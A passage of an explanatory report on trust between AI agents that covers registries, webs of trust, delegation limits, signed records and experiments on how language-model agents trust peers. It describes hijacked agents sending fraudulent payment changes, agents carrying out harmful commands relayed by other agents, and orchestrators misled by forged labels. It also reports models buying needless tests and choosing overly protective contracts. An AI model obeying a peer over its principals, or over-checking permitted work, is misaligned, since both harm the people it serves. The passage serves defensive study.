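Hood invites existing credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax to score agents as well as people. They could do so over the ordinary web without adopting the rest of AGTP, and Hood argues that they already have the data systems and dispute procedures needed. The draft treats a bureau's scoring formula as its intellectual property but advises bureaus to publish a description of the formula and its weights. A receiving agent needs that description to know whether a score covers the conduct relevant to its decision.

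Competition between bureaus helps only if their mistakes are independent. Two bureaus with different formulas will both be wrong if they use the same false records from the peer's operator. Hood also leaves open how to combine scores from several issuers. If one bureau gives the supplier's agent 0.85 and another gives it 0.40, a cautious rule for payments is to use the lower score. A hacked bureau could then block an honest agent but couldn't by itself get a bad one accepted.

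### AgentFacts

AgentFacts belongs to NANDA, a project to build an index of agents across the internet. For each agent, the index holds a record of up to 120 bytes that points to the agent's AgentFacts file or to a company's own registry. Issuers govern their own "trust zones", such as an industry or a region, and the index does not act as a universal authority, according to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025). Issuers can sign one another's credentials so that a claim from one zone counts in another. A client can accept only issuers on its list, require at least two independent audits, or check an issuer's own reputation score.

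A signed claim about an agent may still come from the agent's own operator. In an example file from Raskar and colleagues, Salesforce provides a translation agent and also issues the certificate that rates it "verified", so the rating is a self-report. The file lists a separate auditor for the agent's performance figures, which makes those figures better evidence if the auditor is independent. A client should therefore compare the issuer's name with the provider's before it counts a certificate as outside confirmation.

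The design is meant to revoke credentials in under a second, partly by using credentials that last less than five minutes. Expiry alone is too slow, because a client could accept a revoked credential until it expires. The client would have to query the issuer's revocation list at every use. The list matters even more for the certificate in the Salesforce example, which lasts a year. Raskar and colleagues give no measurements of revocation speed and leave procedures for resolving disputes to future work.

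### PANDA's web of trust

To join a PANDA collective, an agent's operator proves the agent's identity to one or more members outside the system, for instance at a meeting where people check one another's keys. Each of these members then signs a certificate containing the newcomer's key, identity, advertised abilities and the time. The members verify only the newcomer's identity, so a certificate doesn't show that the newcomer can do what it advertises.

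Each agent then chooses an anchor and a depth *n*. The anchor is either the agent itself or a "genesis" agent, one of those that founded the collective. The trusted set grows in steps:

*T*₀ = {anchor}

*T*ₖ = *T*ₖ₋₁ ∪ {*x* : some *y* in *T*ₖ₋₁ has issued a valid certificate to *x*}

The agent trusts everyone in *T*ₙ, which means every agent it can reach from the anchor through at most *n* certifications.

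Suppose A, the purchasing agent, uses itself as the anchor. A has certified B, its freight company's agent. B has certified C, a warehouse's agent, and C has certified D, the supplier's agent. E belongs to a fraudster, and at first nobody has certified it. Then B certifies E without properly checking who runs it.

| Depth | Whom A trusts at first | Whom A trusts after B's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| *n* = 1 | B | B |
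| *n* = 2 | B, C | B, C, E |
| *n* = 3 | B, C, D | B, C, D, E and everyone E certifies |

At a depth of 2, A now trusts the fraudster but not the supplier. To include the supplier, A has to raise the depth to 3, but then it also trusts every false identity that E certifies. Under this rule, A cannot exclude only E. It can reduce the depth to 1, but then it loses C and D as well. If D had made the mistake instead of B, E would be four steps away and A would not trust it at any of these depths.

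A collective can require two certificates to join, so E would have to fool a second member. But once the fraudster has two identities inside, those two can certify every later one. The rule for trusting an agent still requires only one chain.

PANDA removes agents only for failing to respond. If an agent doesn't answer a member's ping, other members try too, and if they get no answer either, the collective drops it. An agent that learns of its removal can cancel it by announcing itself again. This handles crashes and broken connections sensibly, but it doesn't address fraud.

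### What the PANDA experiments tested

Laws and Nita-Rotaru tested the trust rule by simulating a collective of 1,000 agents. The agents joined over 60 seconds, each with two certificates from randomly chosen members. For another 30 seconds, about one agent joined and one left every second. With a genesis agent as the anchor and a depth of 3, an agent trusted nearly 70% of the others. With itself as the anchor, it trusted nearly 100 agents, or about 10%. Requiring three certificates instead of two increased these shares, but by less than requiring two instead of one. In a collective of 2,000, each agent trusted more peers but a slightly smaller share of the total.

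The reported "trusted precision" above 99% is the share of trusted peers that are still running, not the share that are honest. The simulation had no fraudsters or careless certifiers, so it shows how far trust spreads and that it survives turnover, but not whether the trusted agents are trustworthy. Trusting more agents also increases exposure to fraud. If ten of the 1,000 agents were fraudsters with valid certificates, an agent that trusted 70% of the collective would trust about seven of them.

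The more impressive results are about fault tolerance. Teams of agents answered questions from HotPotQA, whose questions each require facts from two Wikipedia pages. When at least one agent crashed during every task, PANDA finished all the tasks and three rival systems finished none. In another test, one agent in each team always returned an irrelevant search result. With access to all the pages, PANDA's three ways of organising a team gave exactly the right answer 58.5% to 69.5% of the time, compared with 1% to 45% for the rivals. PANDA did well because it replaced the faulty agent with a working one. It did not use its certificates to spot the fault, and an agent that returned plausible but false answers would be much harder to catch.

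Laws and Nita-Rotaru also used formal verification, in which a program checks a mathematical model of the system. The check confirmed three properties, none of which concerns whom an agent trusts: completed tasks have all the abilities they need, no agent wrongly believes it is on a team, and every task eventually finishes or fails.

### Whether trust passes along a chain

PANDA treats trust as transitive up to the chosen depth, so if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C. But A may trust B because B delivers freight on time, which is little evidence that B can spot a fraudster. PGP, the email encryption program that inspired PANDA's design, lets users record separately whether a key is genuine and how far they trust its owner to certify others. PANDA's rule doesn't make this distinction, so every agent it trusts can also vouch for others within that depth.

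Even good judges make mistakes, and these add up. Suppose each certification has a 0.9 chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three links from A to D are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

The chance that the whole chain holds is 0.48 over seven links, the greatest finite depth in the PANDA tests. This is not the chance that D is trustworthy. D could be trustworthy even if a link failed, because careless certifiers certify honest agents too.

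The links are not independent if all three certifiers relied on the same source, such as one company database. If their errors always coincide, the chance that they are all right stays at 0.9 however long the chain is. A shared source does more harm when several vouchers assess the same peer. Suppose half of all unknown peers are sound, and a voucher approves every sound peer and a tenth of the unsound ones. One approval raises the chance that a peer is sound to 0.5/0.55, or 0.91. A second, independent approval raises it to 0.99. If both vouchers looked the peer up in the same database, the second approval adds nothing. The purchasing agent therefore needs to know what each voucher checked as well as how many vouched.

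Attackers also break the assumption of independence by choosing whom to ask. If one member turns a fraudster away, the fraudster can try another. If each member has a 1% chance of being fooled, a fraudster who can try 100 members has a 63% chance of getting a certificate (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A 0.9 success rate for the average certificate therefore can't be assumed for the certificates that fraudsters hold.

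An agent shouldn't automatically trust a peer because a third party vouches for it. The third party's word is useful evidence if the third party checked what it is vouching for, has a record of checking well, and would lose something by being wrong.

### Delegation and shrinking authority

Delegation raises a related problem, because an agent may pass on part of its authority along with a task. If a hijacked agent could create a helper with more authority than its own, it could get around any limit by asking the helper to act. Trujillo therefore requires that a child agent's permissions be a subset of its parent's. The child may have the same permissions or fewer, but nothing new:

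*P*₃ ⊆ *P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁

Here *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ are the permissions of the first, second and third agents. A parent that can read and write data can create a child that only reads it, but not one with administrator rights.

Before a parent can create a child, four checks have to succeed:

1. The parent's certificate lists this kind of child.
2. The registry, consulted live, shows that the child's template is registered and not revoked.
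3. The parent has every permission the child would get.
4. The parent has not reached its maximum number of children.

The first two checks are both needed because the parent's certificate may predate a revocation, and a registry lookup alone would let any agent ask for any kind of child. If all four checks succeed, the child gets a certificate that names its parent. Anyone can then follow the signatures back from child to parent to registry.

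Standard certificate software checks who signed each certificate but not the permissions it carries, so it would accept a child certificate with far more authority than its parent. Trujillo warns that a system relying on the signatures alone has "no containment at all". Each program that receives a request has to compare the child's and parent's permissions itself.

Trujillo found other gaps by building the system and attacking it. In an earlier version, an agent could hold a certificate that let it issue more certificates, so it could create child agents without asking the registry. The current version forbids such certificates, but its diagram still shows a parent agent issuing its child's certificate, a chain that software following the new rule would reject. The draft lists three "independent" implementations, all from the same GitHub account, so an implementation by someone else would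 better test whether the text is clear.

The subset rule also doesn't cap the combined total when an agent delegates to several helpers. If the purchasing agent may pay up to €50,000 in total and creates five helpers with the same limit, each helper's limit satisfies the rule, but together they could pay €250,000. To prevent this, the purchasing agent could split its budget among the helpers, or a shared counter could keep their combined payments within €50,000.

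### Why a sound first agent doesn't vouch for the third

Suppose the supplier's agent sends a scanned bank letter to a document agent, which forwards it to a text-recognition agent at another company. The third agent misreads the account number, or changes it on an attacker's instructions. The supplier's agent receives the incorrect result, signs it and sends it to the manufacturer. It passes every check because it is authorised, healthy and honest.

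Shrinking authority doesn't help here, because the harm came from the third agent's answer. That agent may have had permission only to read one document, and it never exceeded that permission. The first agent may not know that the third exists, since it chose only the second. The purchasing agent should therefore ask where the account number came from, and treat it as no more reliable than the least reliable agent that could have changed it.

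Trujillo requires a signed grant before one company's agents can create agents from another company's template. The grant must name the template, the permissions, the duration and the maximum number of agents, and the company that gave it can revoke it without the other's consent. The grant limits what an outside agent may do, but it doesn't make the agent's work more accurate.

### Endorsements in AgentMesh

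Microsoft's specification for AgentMesh rules out automatic transitive trust. If A trusts B and B trusts C, A must still complete its own handshake with C. This prevents one careless agent from getting many others trusted, but A's and B's checks on C aren't independent. Both agents look up C's key, status and score in the registry, so a false entry there would mislead them both.

Third parties can also endorse an agent's abilities, integrity, compliance, identity or reference values for attestation. Other agents may lower the score they require of a peer endorsed by a trusted authority, but the handshake must still succeed. Endorsements are unsigned in this July 2025 version of the specification. Microsoft warns that malicious endorsers can make up claims, and tells agents to treat endorsements as information, not proof. Letting endorsements lower the required score is hard to reconcile with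 that warning, because a forged endorsement that lowered the requirement from 700 to 600 would let in a peer with 650 points. A cautious operator should leave the requirement unchanged until Microsoft adds signatures.

AgentMesh also lets agents grant permissions to one another. The steps Microsoft lists for a grant don't include checking that the grantor has the permission itself, so an implementation that followed only those steps would let agents grant permissions they don't have. If attackers take over an agent, an emergency command cancels every permission it has granted, but not the permissions that its recipients have granted to others. If Alice's agent gave Bob's agent a permission, and Bob's agent gave one to Carol's, cancelling the grants from Alice's agent doesn't cancel the permission Carol's agent got from Bob's. No similar command cancels all of a hacked agent's endorsements,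 so an operator has to remove them one endorsed agent at a time.

### Records that both sides sign

When a deal between two agents goes wrong, each company usually has only its own log, which it could have edited. Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, an individual Internet-Draft, proposes a record that both sides sign. For the change of bank account, it would work as follows:

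1. **Request.** The supplier's agent signs the exact terms, the manufacturer's name, a random number, the time and a deadline.
2. **Checks.** The purchasing agent verifies the supplier's identity and runs its fixed checks at the point where the change would take effect.
3. **Outcome.** The purchasing agent signs the result of each check and what it did, such as making the change, refusing it or referring it to a person.
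4. **Acknowledgement.** Each side signs that it has received the other's statement, which doesn't mean that it agrees.

The signed outcome includes a hash of the full set of checks and must mark each one as pass, fail or not evaluated, with a reason. If the manufacturer skipped the phone call and left it out of the record, anyone with the list of checks could see that it was missing. A refusal also produces a complete record, so the supplier couldn't later say that the manufacturer had ignored its request.

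The draft labels broken-off exchanges differently depending on whether the request may never have arrived, or the other side ran out of time or refused to sign. When the supplier can't produce signed requests, the manufacturer may go ahead if its policy explicitly allows this, but the record must show the lower level of assurance. Either side can register its records with a public log, so an outsider who trusts neither company can check them. Mih recommends registering hashes instead of readable text, because the log could otherwise reveal a company's customers.

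These records would be better evidence of an agent's track record than the reviews in open registries, which hardly ever link to a real task. But two colluding companies could still sign records of deals that never happened. The records also do more to settle disputes than to prevent losses. If an attacker hijacked the supplier's agent, the signed request would look like any honest request when it arrived, though it would later help the manufacturer show who had asked for the change.

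Mih has not yet settled the message formats or how to link records across several agents, and leaves it to other systems to establish whose keys to trust. In the misread bank letter case, the manufacturer could prove that the supplier's agent sent the wrong account number, but it would have to ask the supplier for the records that lead back to the text-recognition agent.

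## Calibration: how language-model agents trust one another in experiments

In an AI agent, the language model often reads the signed records, trust scores and status reports and decides what to do about them. Calibration is the match between how far an agent trusts a peer and how reliable the peer is. Trusting too much leads an agent to act on bad requests, while checking too much uses more resources than it saves.

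Either mistake can be expensive. If the purchasing agent wrongly accepts one new bank account, the manufacturer loses €40,000. If it has staff phone the supplier about each of 200 routine messages a day, at €10 a call, the calls cost the same amount in 20 working days.

Even with formal checks, a model may still have to judge how far to trust another agent. Some checks run in ordinary code, such as the AgentMesh handshake, which rejects a peer below the minimum score regardless of the model's output. But a developer can also give the model a check as a tool and let it decide when to use it. The model may then have to interpret a "degraded" status or an attestation with one warning. Researchers have only recently begun to test how models make such decisions, mostly with simple tasks.

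### The escape-room game

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how much agents pay to check one another. Four agents, A to D, need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent has one arithmetic puzzle, and its answer is one part of the password. For the other three puzzles, an agent can see who has endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, it has three options:

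- **Pass:** do nothing.
- **Verify:** pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently.
- **Volunteer:** submit a password. If it is right, all surviving agents escape. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies.

If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. Each agent starts with four coins. Its score is the number of coins it has left if it escapes, and zero otherwise.

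The same language model plays A, B and C, while D follows a script that determines when its answer is wrong. The game never announces D's errors, but the others can infer one if somebody checks D's puzzle and gets a different answer, or if a volunteer dies.

Some models check a lot whoever their teammates are, so the number of checks alone doesn't measure trust. Chen therefore compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasons normally within a game but remembers nothing from earlier ones:

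change = checks per game with memory − checks per game without memory

A large drop when D is reliable counts as trust. Chen tested six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model played at least 50 games without memory, five runs with memory and a reliable D, and ten runs of 11 games for each of five failure schedules.

### Learning to stop checking

The table shows the combined number of checks A, B and C made per game. The last column covers runs in which D was wrong only in the first game, and includes only the games after it.

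| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Change | Memory, D wrong once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

The four larger models checked far less once their teammates had a good record. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked only slightly less, and the drop could be due to chance. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is unclear because Chen calls its drop statistically significant in the main text but not in the appendix.

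Most of the drop came from A, B and C checking one another less. Multiplying the total checks by the share aimed at D gives a rough estimate of the checks on D. For Opus, these fell from about 1.2 to 0.2 per game, less than a third of its total drop. For GPT-5.1, they fell from 0.20 to 0.06, out of a total drop of 2.38. The models seem to have learned mainly that the team as a whole was reliable. That was a sensible conclusion when D was always right, but it makes the drop weaker evidence that they can judge one particular peer.

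### Losing trust and regaining it

In one schedule, D was right for three games and then wrong in the fourth and fifth. When D was right, Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game, up from 1.33 with a reliable D, and Sonnet averaged 2.87, up from 2.20. Both still checked much less than they did without memory.

Chen concludes that a failure in the first game delays or weakens trust. The results for Opus, GPT-5.1 and especially Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept checking about as often as it did without memory, fit this conclusion. Sonnet is an exception, since it made 2.19 checks per game after an early failure and 2.20 with a D that never failed.

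The models also differed in which agents they checked. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 3% to 28%. Opus and Sonnet stayed at about 25%, the share D would get if they spread their checks evenly. Concentrating on the culprit avoids unnecessary checks when one agent is at fault, as in this game. Checking everyone makes more sense if the error might come from something the agents share, such as a faulty database.

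Opus and Sonnet singled out D for checking after it failed twice in a row. When D was wrong in the first two games, Opus aimed 53% of its checks at D and Sonnet 57%. When the two failures came in games one and five, the shares were 37% and 24%. The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases.

Chen suggests that agents remember a peer as a short story, and that two failures in a row fit the story "D is unreliable" better than two scattered ones. Reacting more strongly to consecutive failures may also be reasonable, since they can be a sign of a lasting fault. Some of the gap probably comes from the averaging, because with scattered failures, three of the nine games in the average took place before the second failure.

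Trust generally returned more slowly than it had formed, and most models were still checking more at the end of the 11 games than they did with a reliable D. A good start helped D with some models and hurt it with others. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D if the two failures had followed three good games, and 55% if they had come at the start. GPT-5.1 aimed 92% of its checks at D if the failures had followed the good games, and 82% if they had come at the start.

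### What trust was worth

GPT-5.1 had the highest score in all six conditions, from 3.80 coins per agent with a reliable D to 2.60 after three early failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash always had the lowest, between 0.69 and 1.17. In the runs with failures, 44% of Flash's agents survived, compared with 84% of GPT-5.1's. Of the Flash deaths, 99% occurred because nobody had volunteered.

The ranking of the other models depended on how often D failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 when D was reliable but 1.92 when D failed in the first two games. Sonnet's scores differed less, at 3.08 and 2.71 respectively.

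Chen takes these results as a warning against requiring agents to check one another as much as possible. The warning is reasonable for work in which delay is harmful, but the game strongly favours this conclusion because it kills agents for waiting and every check lowers the score. GPT-5.4-mini formed little trust and still scored 3.44 with a reliable D, ahead of both Claude models, because it had never checked much. The game therefore rewards light checking at least as much as it rewards knowing whom to trust. A manufacturer that can hold a €40,000 payment for a day at almost no cost should check more than the winning model did.

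The samples are also small. Flash scored higher when D failed once (1.17) than when D never failed (0.86), which is probably noise. The puzzles involve only one- and two-digit arithmetic, and the companies have since released newer models.

For dealings between companies, the most important limitation is that D is unreliable but not deceptive, so it never behaves well in order to exploit the others later. A model that stops checking after a few good games does well against D, but a patient fraudster could easily exploit it. The agents also had only D's track record to go on, which they had to infer. They had no information about whether D was suspended, unsupervised or short of working parts.

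### Reacting by the right amount

Chen's game can show that a model reacts to a peer's record, but not whether it reacts by the right amount. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, compared seven models, most of them newer than Chen's, with a calculated optimum. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about a partner, such as whether to rely on it, test it, help it or take over its work. The instructions state all the rules and prices, so a program can work out the cost of every choice:

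cost of a choice = expected cost now + expected cost of the best decisions afterwards

A decision is correct if no other choice has a lower total. This extends the earlier model of a costly check to several steps.

GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 97% of the scenarios, while the other six models did so in 57% to 82%. One common mistake was to buy unnecessary tests. In 32 scenarios where testing was not the best first step, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have had no value even if they had been free, because the result could not have improved any later decision. Some models also skipped tests that were worth their price. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped 8 of 42.

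Models can also respond to evidence in the right direction but choose too much protection. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Gemini and Sonnet chose a performance contract after a success and a guaranteed contract after a failure, both more protective than the best choice.

To test whether better information would help, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states in 24 scenarios, which is more than any real trust score could provide. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones, for a net gain of one correct decision each. The sample is too small to measure the effect precisely, but the results suggest that an accurate score won't by itself make an agent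 well calibrated.

The purchasing agent would face a harder problem, because nobody would tell it how often hijacked agents ask for account changes or how much each mistake would cost. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect result shows that a model can make these decisions well when it is given those figures, but it doesn't show that a model can estimate them.

### Whether models obey peers more than people

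The evidence on how far language-model agents trust one another conflicts. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested carried out a harmful command when another agent passed it on. The paper attributes this to implicit trust between agents and suggests that models apply different security rules to peers than to people.

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) found that models were more reluctant to help an AI agent than a human. They gave 24 models 504 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, along with 192 control requests that shifted nobody's power. Each request came in two versions, one from a human and one from a user who claimed to be an AI agent. The odds of refusal were 2.0 to 2.2 times as high for the agent on requests about power, and 1.4 times as high on the controls. The researchers point out that an agent might therefore get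 more help by posing as a human.

The two results can both be true. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, the request came from another agent in the same system, and the agent receiving it had the tools to carry it out. In *PowerBench*, an unknown user asked for advice in a single message, and the models had their reasoning switched off. Models may be wary of an AI agent that approaches them as a user but still trust one that works alongside them. If so, the purchasing agent's response could depend on whether its developer presents the supplier's agent as an outside user or as part of the team.

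Models may also accept a peer's answer to a factual question more readily if the peer is an AI. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 17.4% when they were labelled as AI assistants, and 11.8% when they were labelled as human. The rates for unlabelled and human-labelled peers are not reliably different.

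A claim of expertise makes a bigger difference. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models how nine others had answered yes-or-no questions. On a reading test, the models went along with a wrong answer 36.5% of the time if it came from "experts" and 16.0% if it came from other language models. Answers from "friends" had about the same influence as those from language models. Every group was right only half the time, so the labels were no guide to accuracy.

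### Credentials, track records and labels

A stated safety credential also affects which answers models follow. In another test by Soffer and colleagues, models followed the wrong answer 19.6% of the time when the prompt described its sources as "safety-aligned" and 6.2% when it described them as not safety-aligned. The credential was only a phrase in the prompt, with no signature or proof, and had nothing to do with the questions.

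Models also responded to meaningless labels. When Soffer and colleagues assigned a model to a blue group, it followed wrong answers from other blue agents 16.4% of the time and from green agents 4.2%. Asking models to reason step by step cut the rate for unlabelled peers from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the differences between groups. An operator that turns off reasoning to save money may therefore make its agents easier to sway.

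A peer's stated track record influences a model more than its job title does. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) showed three small open models a peer's argument for a different answer. They described the peer as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, and varied its stated record on similar questions. They measured the odds that the model would choose the peer's answer over its own earlier one. The table converts their results into multiples of those odds.

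| Model | Strong instead of poor record | Professor instead of ordinary person |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | × 1.8 | × 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | × 2.4 | × 1.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | × 6.7 | × 2.2 |

All three models trusted a professor with a poor record less than a peer with no description. They were right to weigh track record above title, but the record was again just a sentence in the prompt, and a dishonest peer could write such a sentence about itself.

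Models may be worse at working out another agent's track record themselves. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that they use past interactions poorly, rely on superficial cues and give too much weight to peers' opinions. Chen's larger models did use past games, but they carried a running summary from game to game and had only three teammates to track. An agent that deals with hundreds of suppliers may need software to keep the records and calculate the scores.

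Agreement among peers can mislead an agent too. Batra and colleagues had three copies of a model exchange answers for 12 rounds and measured *ρ*, the correlation between their errors. The number of independent opinions the three are worth is

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

*n* is 3 if the copies' errors are unrelated and 1 if the copies are always right or wrong together. On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, *n* fell to between 1.02 and 1.07 after they saw one another's answers. When copies reconsidered without seeing one another's answers, *n* stayed between 1.70 and 2.10. If the purchasing agent asks three agents about a bank account after they have discussed it, it gets little more than one opinion.

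### A verified label can still mislead

In most of these experiments, the labels were unverified text. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also tested verified labels. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents, chose among four subagents, one of which had a harmful goal. The orchestrator could see labels such as each subagent's model family. It obtained the harmful subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the set of models behind them also changed in the paper's examples.

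Harm scores rose when the labels came with proof that they were genuine. Mao and colleagues compared ordinary labels with these attested ones in three software frameworks, using one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3. With attested labels, the final-harm score rose from 17.6 to 24.1 in one framework, from 20.6 to 23.4 in another, and from 16.7 to 16.9 in the third. Mao and colleagues think attestation made the labels more convincing, although a genuine model name doesn't show whether a subagent has a harmful goal. The evidence is limited, since hiding the labels also raised the harm score slightly in two of the frameworks. But the explanation is plausible, and it would apply equally to a supplier's agent with a valid certificate and hijacked instructions.

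No published experiment appears to have tested how a model responds to a governance or health signal about a peer, such as a quarantine notice or a falling response ratio. In the closest experiments, the unverified "safety-aligned" label and the attested model names each led some models to trust peers they shouldn't have. A status of "normal" might similarly persuade a purchasing agent to skip the phone call about a new bank account, and nobody has shown that "quarantined" would reliably stop it from paying. The manufacturer would be safer enforcing the phone call and the payment block in ordinary code, where the model can't override them.

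## Testing: how proposed trust models are evaluated

Ordinary code enforces even a bad rule, so before a manufacturer lets a trust model decide which suppliers' agents to block, it needs evidence that the model blocks the right ones. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014), an early paper on agents that rate one another, limits the purpose of trust models to telling good agents from bad ones, rather than making agents behave well.

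An effective trust model accepts few bad peers and refuses few good ones. It also detects quickly when a good peer turns bad, costs less than the losses it prevents, and keeps working after peers have learned its rules. These aims conflict, because a higher threshold keeps out more good peers as well as more bad ones, and faster detection costs more. If a hijacked agent sends one fraudulent notice a day and the buyer rechecks a random 5% of notices, the buyer will take 20 days on average to catch one. Rechecking half would cut the average to two days but cost ten times as much.

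### Why most flagged peers are sound

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 peers are compromised. A check catches 95% of the compromised peers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore flags 95 compromised peers and 495 sound ones, 590 in all:

share of flagged peers that are compromised = 95 / 590 ≈ 16%

Overall accuracy is a poor measure when bad peers are rare. The check gives the right answer for 95% of peers, but accepting every peer would be right for 99% and catch no bad ones.

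A system that automatically quarantined every flagged peer would cut off five sound agents for each compromised one. If it repeated the check daily and the errors were independent from day to day, it would quarantine about half of all sound peers at least once within two weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%).

The check would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of sound peers for half of its flags to be right. A second, independent check of the 590 flagged peers, with the same error rates, would raise the share of correct flags from 16% to 78%. It would also clear about five of the compromised peers, so roughly ten would go undetected instead of five.

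The share of compromised peers in a test matters just as much. If half of the 10,000 peers were compromised, 95% of the same check's flags would be right. A developer who tests on equal numbers of good and bad agents can honestly report that figure, but a buyer few of whose peers are compromised can still find that most alarms are false.

### Quarantining or checking the flagged peers

The table shows the value of a graduated response, using the figures from the earlier model of trust levels. It gives the total result for three sizes of loss from a compromised peer when each of the 10,000 peers makes one request. Dealing with a sound peer adds 10 to the total, and a closer check, which always gives the right answer, subtracts 1.

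| Policy | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every peer | 89,000 | −1,000 | −901,000 |
| Quarantine flagged peers, accept the rest | 93,550 | 89,050 | 44,050 |
| Check flagged peers closely, accept the rest | 97,910 | 93,410 | 48,410 |
| Check every peer closely | 89,000 | 89,000 | 89,000 |

Checking flagged peers beats quarantining them by 4,360 in every column, because 590 checks recover 495 good deals. The advantage disappears if a check costs more than about 8.4. When a single loss is as large as 10,000, as with new bank accounts, the five compromised peers that the first check missed cost 50,000 in total, so the buyer should check everyone.

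These totals are calculated from assumed figures, and a real closer check would make mistakes too. They also leave out harm that spreads during the investigation. Briefly holding risky requests can prevent that harm without cutting the peer off entirely.

### Five kinds of evidence

Developers have offered very different kinds of evidence for their proposals.

| Evidence | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
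|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance test | OpenAgenet rejects invalid registrations | The software follows its own rules | Whether the rules pick out bad peers |
| Worked scenario | AgentMesh rejects a peer with 500 points | How the rules apply to one case | How common such cases are |
| Simulation | Parakhin counts a revoked agent's calls | What follows from the assumptions | Whether the assumptions are realistic |
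| Attack test | Jin and colleagues alter a guardrail | Whether the defence stops that attack | Whether it stops other attacks |
| Field data | Xiong and colleagues study ERC-8004 | What happens in real use | Whether another design would do better |

Even weak evidence can be useful. Sato's worked scenario, for example, exposed a mismatch with the draft's formula. But most tests so far check whether software follows its rules or withstands tampering. Very few measure how many bad peers a trust model accepts and how many good ones it refuses, which is what a buyer most needs to know.

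Field data are scarce and mostly show the state of the market, as in Liang's survey of unreachable public agents. Chen's escape-room game used real language models but had no deceptive player, so it didn't test resistance to peers that adapt.

Reid and colleagues list evaluating multi-agent systems as a gap in current methods. They also point out that succeeding consistently over repeated trials often matters more than being able to succeed at all. An agent that handles each account notice correctly 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

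### Proof-Carrying Agent Actions

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes a certificate for each important action an agent takes. Software first decides whether the action may go ahead. It then records the action, the assumptions behind it, any human approval and the outcome, in a format that stays the same across vendors' platforms. The certificate also states where the action's effects go, whose account it uses, and whether the approval step could have stopped the action. A certificate from the supplier might show, for example, that an employee approved the account change before the agent announced it.

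Wang, who works at Ond Holdings, tested the system on 24 cases, each run on four types of platform, for a total of 96 runs. In each run, the system had to choose whether to allow the action, simulate it first, ask for approval or block it. It chose correctly in all 96 runs, compared with 56 for a set of fixed rules and 36 for a single risk score. The fixed rules caught every severe case, but only 40% of their blocks were correct.

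Wang then removed parts of the system one at a time. The software was right in 84 runs without information about where an action's effects go, and in 88 without information about whether approval could be enforced. Removing the integrity protection didn't change any decision, but the fingerprints that reveal later changes to a record stopped working, and the share of runs with a complete proof fell from 100% to 70.8%. This is decent evidence that each part does something different on these cases.

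The perfect score is much weaker evidence. Wang withholds the cases, the thresholds and the weights behind the risk score to avoid giving others a guide to building the system, so outsiders can't tell whether the cases were hard or whether the two rival methods were any good. Wang accepts that this "is not the same as releasing a full academic benchmark package" and that a perfect result doesn't mean the problem is solved or that the system will do as well in changing conditions.

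The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 96 runs repeat 24 cases. Even in a random sample of real work, 24 correct answers out of 24 would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 12%, at the 95% confidence level. These cases weren't randomly sampled, and only a quarter of the runs called for the action to go straight ahead, whereas most actions in an ordinary business are presumably harmless. The share of alarms that are false could therefore be much higher in use, as in the example of the 10,000 peers.

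A correct decision doesn't always prevent harm. One of the four platform types mainly reports actions after they have happened, so the software may label an action "block" when it is too late to block it. Across all runs, the system received only 51.6% of the platform records it expected, which Wang attributes to the deliberate mix of platforms and treats as a practical limit. The same project maintains both the software and the test cases, so the evaluation is closest to a conformance test.

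### AgentTrust: comparing answers with actions

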